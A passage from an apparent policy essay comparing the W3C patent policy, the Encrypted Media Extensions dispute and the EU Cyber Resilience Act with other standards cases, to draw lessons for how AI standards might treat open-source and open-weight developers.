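Free software won more clearly at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web. In August 2001, a W3C working group in which large technology companies were prominent proposed letting some standards include patented technology, for which patent holders would charge a "reasonable and non-discriminatory" fee.

A patent fee that is reasonable for a company can exclude a free program. Suppose a patent holder asks for €0.10 per copy of a browser. A company can count its copies and pay. A volunteer project that lets anyone copy and share the browser doesn't know how many copies exist and has no sales revenue to cover the fee. Common free software licences also forbid adding such a charge.

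W3C's members, mostly companies, could review the proposal, and W3C's director, the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee, would decide. The public could only comment. More than 2,000 comments arrived, nearly all hostile, and W3C invited free software advocates, including Bruce Perens and Eben Moglen, to join the working group. Apple and Hewlett-Packard also supported royalty-free licensing. The group had a royalty-free draft by February 2002, and Berners-Lee approved the policy in May 2003. The lasting version dates from February 2004.

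Under the policy, an organisation that joins a working group agrees to license for free any of its patents that people need in order to use the resulting standard. It can hold back a patent, but it has to say so early, normally within 150 days of the first public draft. W3C then looks for a way around the patent or drops the feature. Companies keep all their other patents, and those that want royalties can take their work to a different consortium. This made the policy much easier for them to accept.

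W3C needed the objectors, even though they had few votes, because Apache, a free program, ran more than half of all websites at the time. A web standard that Apache could not legally implement would have failed on much of the web, however the members voted.

### Copy protection in the browser

Free software advocates lost their next big fight at W3C. In 2012 Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard way for a web page to use a decryption module in the browser. Film studios require such modules, whose inner workings are secret, to prevent copying. Before EME, viewers had to install separate plug-ins, which were often insecure.

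The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined W3C in 2013 to oppose the plan. It was mainly concerned about the law that protects the modules. In the United States, breaking copy protection can be illegal even if the person copies nothing, so a researcher who looks for security flaws in a module, or a developer who adapts a film for blind viewers, can face a lawsuit. EFF offered a compromise modelled on the patent policy, under which W3C could adopt EME if its members promised not to use the law against people who were otherwise acting legally.

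The members did not agree on the promise, and in July 2017 Berners-Lee approved EME without it. EFF forced a member vote, W3C's first appeal of this kind. Of the 185 members that voted, 108 supported publication, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. W3C published the standard on 18 September, and EFF resigned the same day.

EFF's departure did little harm to W3C. All the major browsers already supported EME, and the streaming companies could have carried on without a standard. Berners-Lee argued that rejecting EME would not end copy protection and that users were better off with a version that ran within the browser's security protections. He was probably right about copy protection for films. But his argument was not a reason to refuse the request to protect researchers, which W3C could have granted while still approving EME.

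Small developers soon ran into the problem EFF had predicted. In 2019 a programmer building a free browser asked Google for a licence to use its decryption module. Google refused after four months, saying it did not support an open-source product of that kind. Although the standard was open to everyone, a browser needed one company's permission to play most commercial films.

### Safety duties for open-source software

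The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022 to make manufacturers responsible for the security of products with digital parts, from doorbells to operating systems. Manufacturers would have to design products securely, repair flaws for years after sale, and report any that attackers were exploiting. Fines could reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

The first draft exempted free and open-source software unless someone supplied it "in the course of a commercial activity". An explanatory recital suggested that charging for technical support could count as commercial. Many open-source projects give their software away while some of their developers sell support, and foundations accept money from companies that use the code. These projects and foundations could not tell from this wording whether they would have a manufacturer's duties.

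In April 2023 about a dozen organisations, including the Eclipse Foundation, Linux Foundation Europe and the Open Source Initiative, complained in an open letter that nobody had consulted them adequately. The Python Software Foundation, which maintains the Python programming language, feared that it could be liable for commercial products containing code it had given away. These groups had no vote, since the Parliament and member states decide EU laws. But their code is in most commercial software, and they warned that projects might stop offering code in Europe.

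Legislators responded by creating a separate category, the "open-source software steward", for organisations other than manufacturers that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. The Act became law in late 2024 and divides the work as follows.

| | Main duties | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer that sells a product | Secure design, risk assessment, repairs, reporting | Yes |
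| Steward, such as a foundation | A written security policy, cooperation with authorities, limited reporting | No |
| Individual contributor to someone else's project | None | No |

Suppose a carmaker builds a free encryption library into a vehicle's entertainment system. The foundation behind the library needs a policy for handling security flaws. The carmaker must check that the library is suitable, repair any flaws it finds and report them to the foundation. The party that earns money from the product therefore bears most of the cost, and the library's volunteers may get some repairs for free.

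The Act's first duties on manufacturers took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers using a flaw in its product must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a repair becoming available. These duties also cover products already on the market. By early December they had applied for less than three months, too short to show whether the reports speed up repairs or mostly add paperwork.

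The steward category has been tested even less. Under the Act as adopted, the article on manufacturers' reports applies early, while the article on stewards starts with the other main duties in December 2027. Foundations have already felt the effects indirectly, because manufacturers have to find out which open-source components they use before they can report flaws in them. Whether the stewards' "light" duties stay light will depend on how much the authorities expect a security policy to contain.

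### What the cases have in common

| Case | In dispute | Who decided | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971, 2010–2022 | Whether manufacturers may set acceptable risk and count cost | National bodies on the text; the Commission and legislators on its legal effect | Manufacturers set criteria, which must meet the law |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2026 | Whether a manufacturer can check its own aircraft | The FAA, partly through Boeing employees; then Congress | Delegation continues under closer supervision |
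| ODF and OOXML, 2006–2008 | Whether ISO should approve Microsoft's format as well | National bodies, one vote each | Approved on the second vote; both formats survive |
| W3C patent policy, 2001–2004 | Whether web standards may carry patent fees | W3C's director, after members' review and public comment | Free licensing |
| Encrypted Media Extensions, 2012–2017 | Whether to approve copy protection without shielding researchers | W3C's director, then a vote of the members | Approved without the shield |
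| Cyber Resilience Act, 2022–2024 | Which duties open-source projects should have | The European Parliament and member states | A lighter category for stewards |

Voting rules mattered most where the vote was close. OOXML's supporters benefited from countries that joined shortly before the vote, and EFF lost its appeal in an organisation whose members were mostly companies. An AI standards body that admits members just before a decision, or charges a fee that only companies can afford, would make similar outcomes more likely.

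But having a vote on a standard mattered less than having control over how it was used afterwards. EFF lost despite having a vote. The Commission could not vote on ISO 14971 but still forced manufacturers to change how they used it, because the standard's value in Europe depended on the Commission's recognition. Hassabis's plan would give open-source representatives seats on a board. Judging by these cases, they would be better protected if a public authority could refuse to recognise the body's standards.

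A threat to leave worked only when the others needed the party that made it. W3C needed the free programs that ran much of the web, and European manufacturers could not easily replace the open-source code in their products. EFF had nothing comparable to withdraw. Microsoft was strong at ISO because it did not depend on the others' approval, since most offices would have kept using its format even if the vote had failed. Open-weight developers probably have some power to threaten to leave today, because many companies build on their models. A small academic project has little unless larger users speak up for it.

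There is less evidence for creating a separate category for non-commercial developers. Only the Cyber Resilience Act did so, and its effects are still unknown. EFF's proposed promise would similarly have protected people who were not competing with the companies, but it failed. One likely reason is that W3C's members would have had to give up a legal power of their own, while EU legislators were assigning duties to others. If so, open AI projects are more likely to get such protection from a legislature than from a standards body run by their competitors.

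In the medical-device and aviation cases, the outside authority also continued to let the manufacturer make the first judgment about risk. It tightened the conditions on that judgment and, in Boeing's case, supervised the people making it more closely. AI regulators will probably adopt a similar arrangement, because companies know their products better than any inspector does. The MAX shows that this arrangement depends heavily on whether the regulator checks the company's assumptions.

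### Where the comparison with AI fails

The disputes over document formats, patents and copy protection were mainly about access and cost. A government that chose the wrong document format could convert its files later. W3C could have replaced a bad patent policy after a few years, and the harm in the meantime would have been fees and missing software. Advocates of openness did not have to show that it was safe, because hardly anyone claimed that a free browser could help kill thousands of people. Their victories are good evidence that open projects need affordable rules, but not that publishing the weights of a highly capable model is harmless.

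Medical devices and the Boeing 737 MAX could physically harm people, but manufacturers and regulators could still control those products after they were sold. The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States for 20 months while Boeing changed the software, and airlines had to comply. Nobody can withdraw an AI model from use in this way once people have private copies of it.

The Cyber Resilience Act is the closest precedent for published weights, because an open-source foundation can't recall its code, just as a developer can't recall a model. The Act places the main duties on the company that sells the finished product. That would work for a hospital system or a hiring tool built on an open-weight model, because the vendor can test and repair the product. But someone who downloads the weights to plan an attack isn't selling a product, so no manufacturer takes on the duties that the original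 developer was spared.
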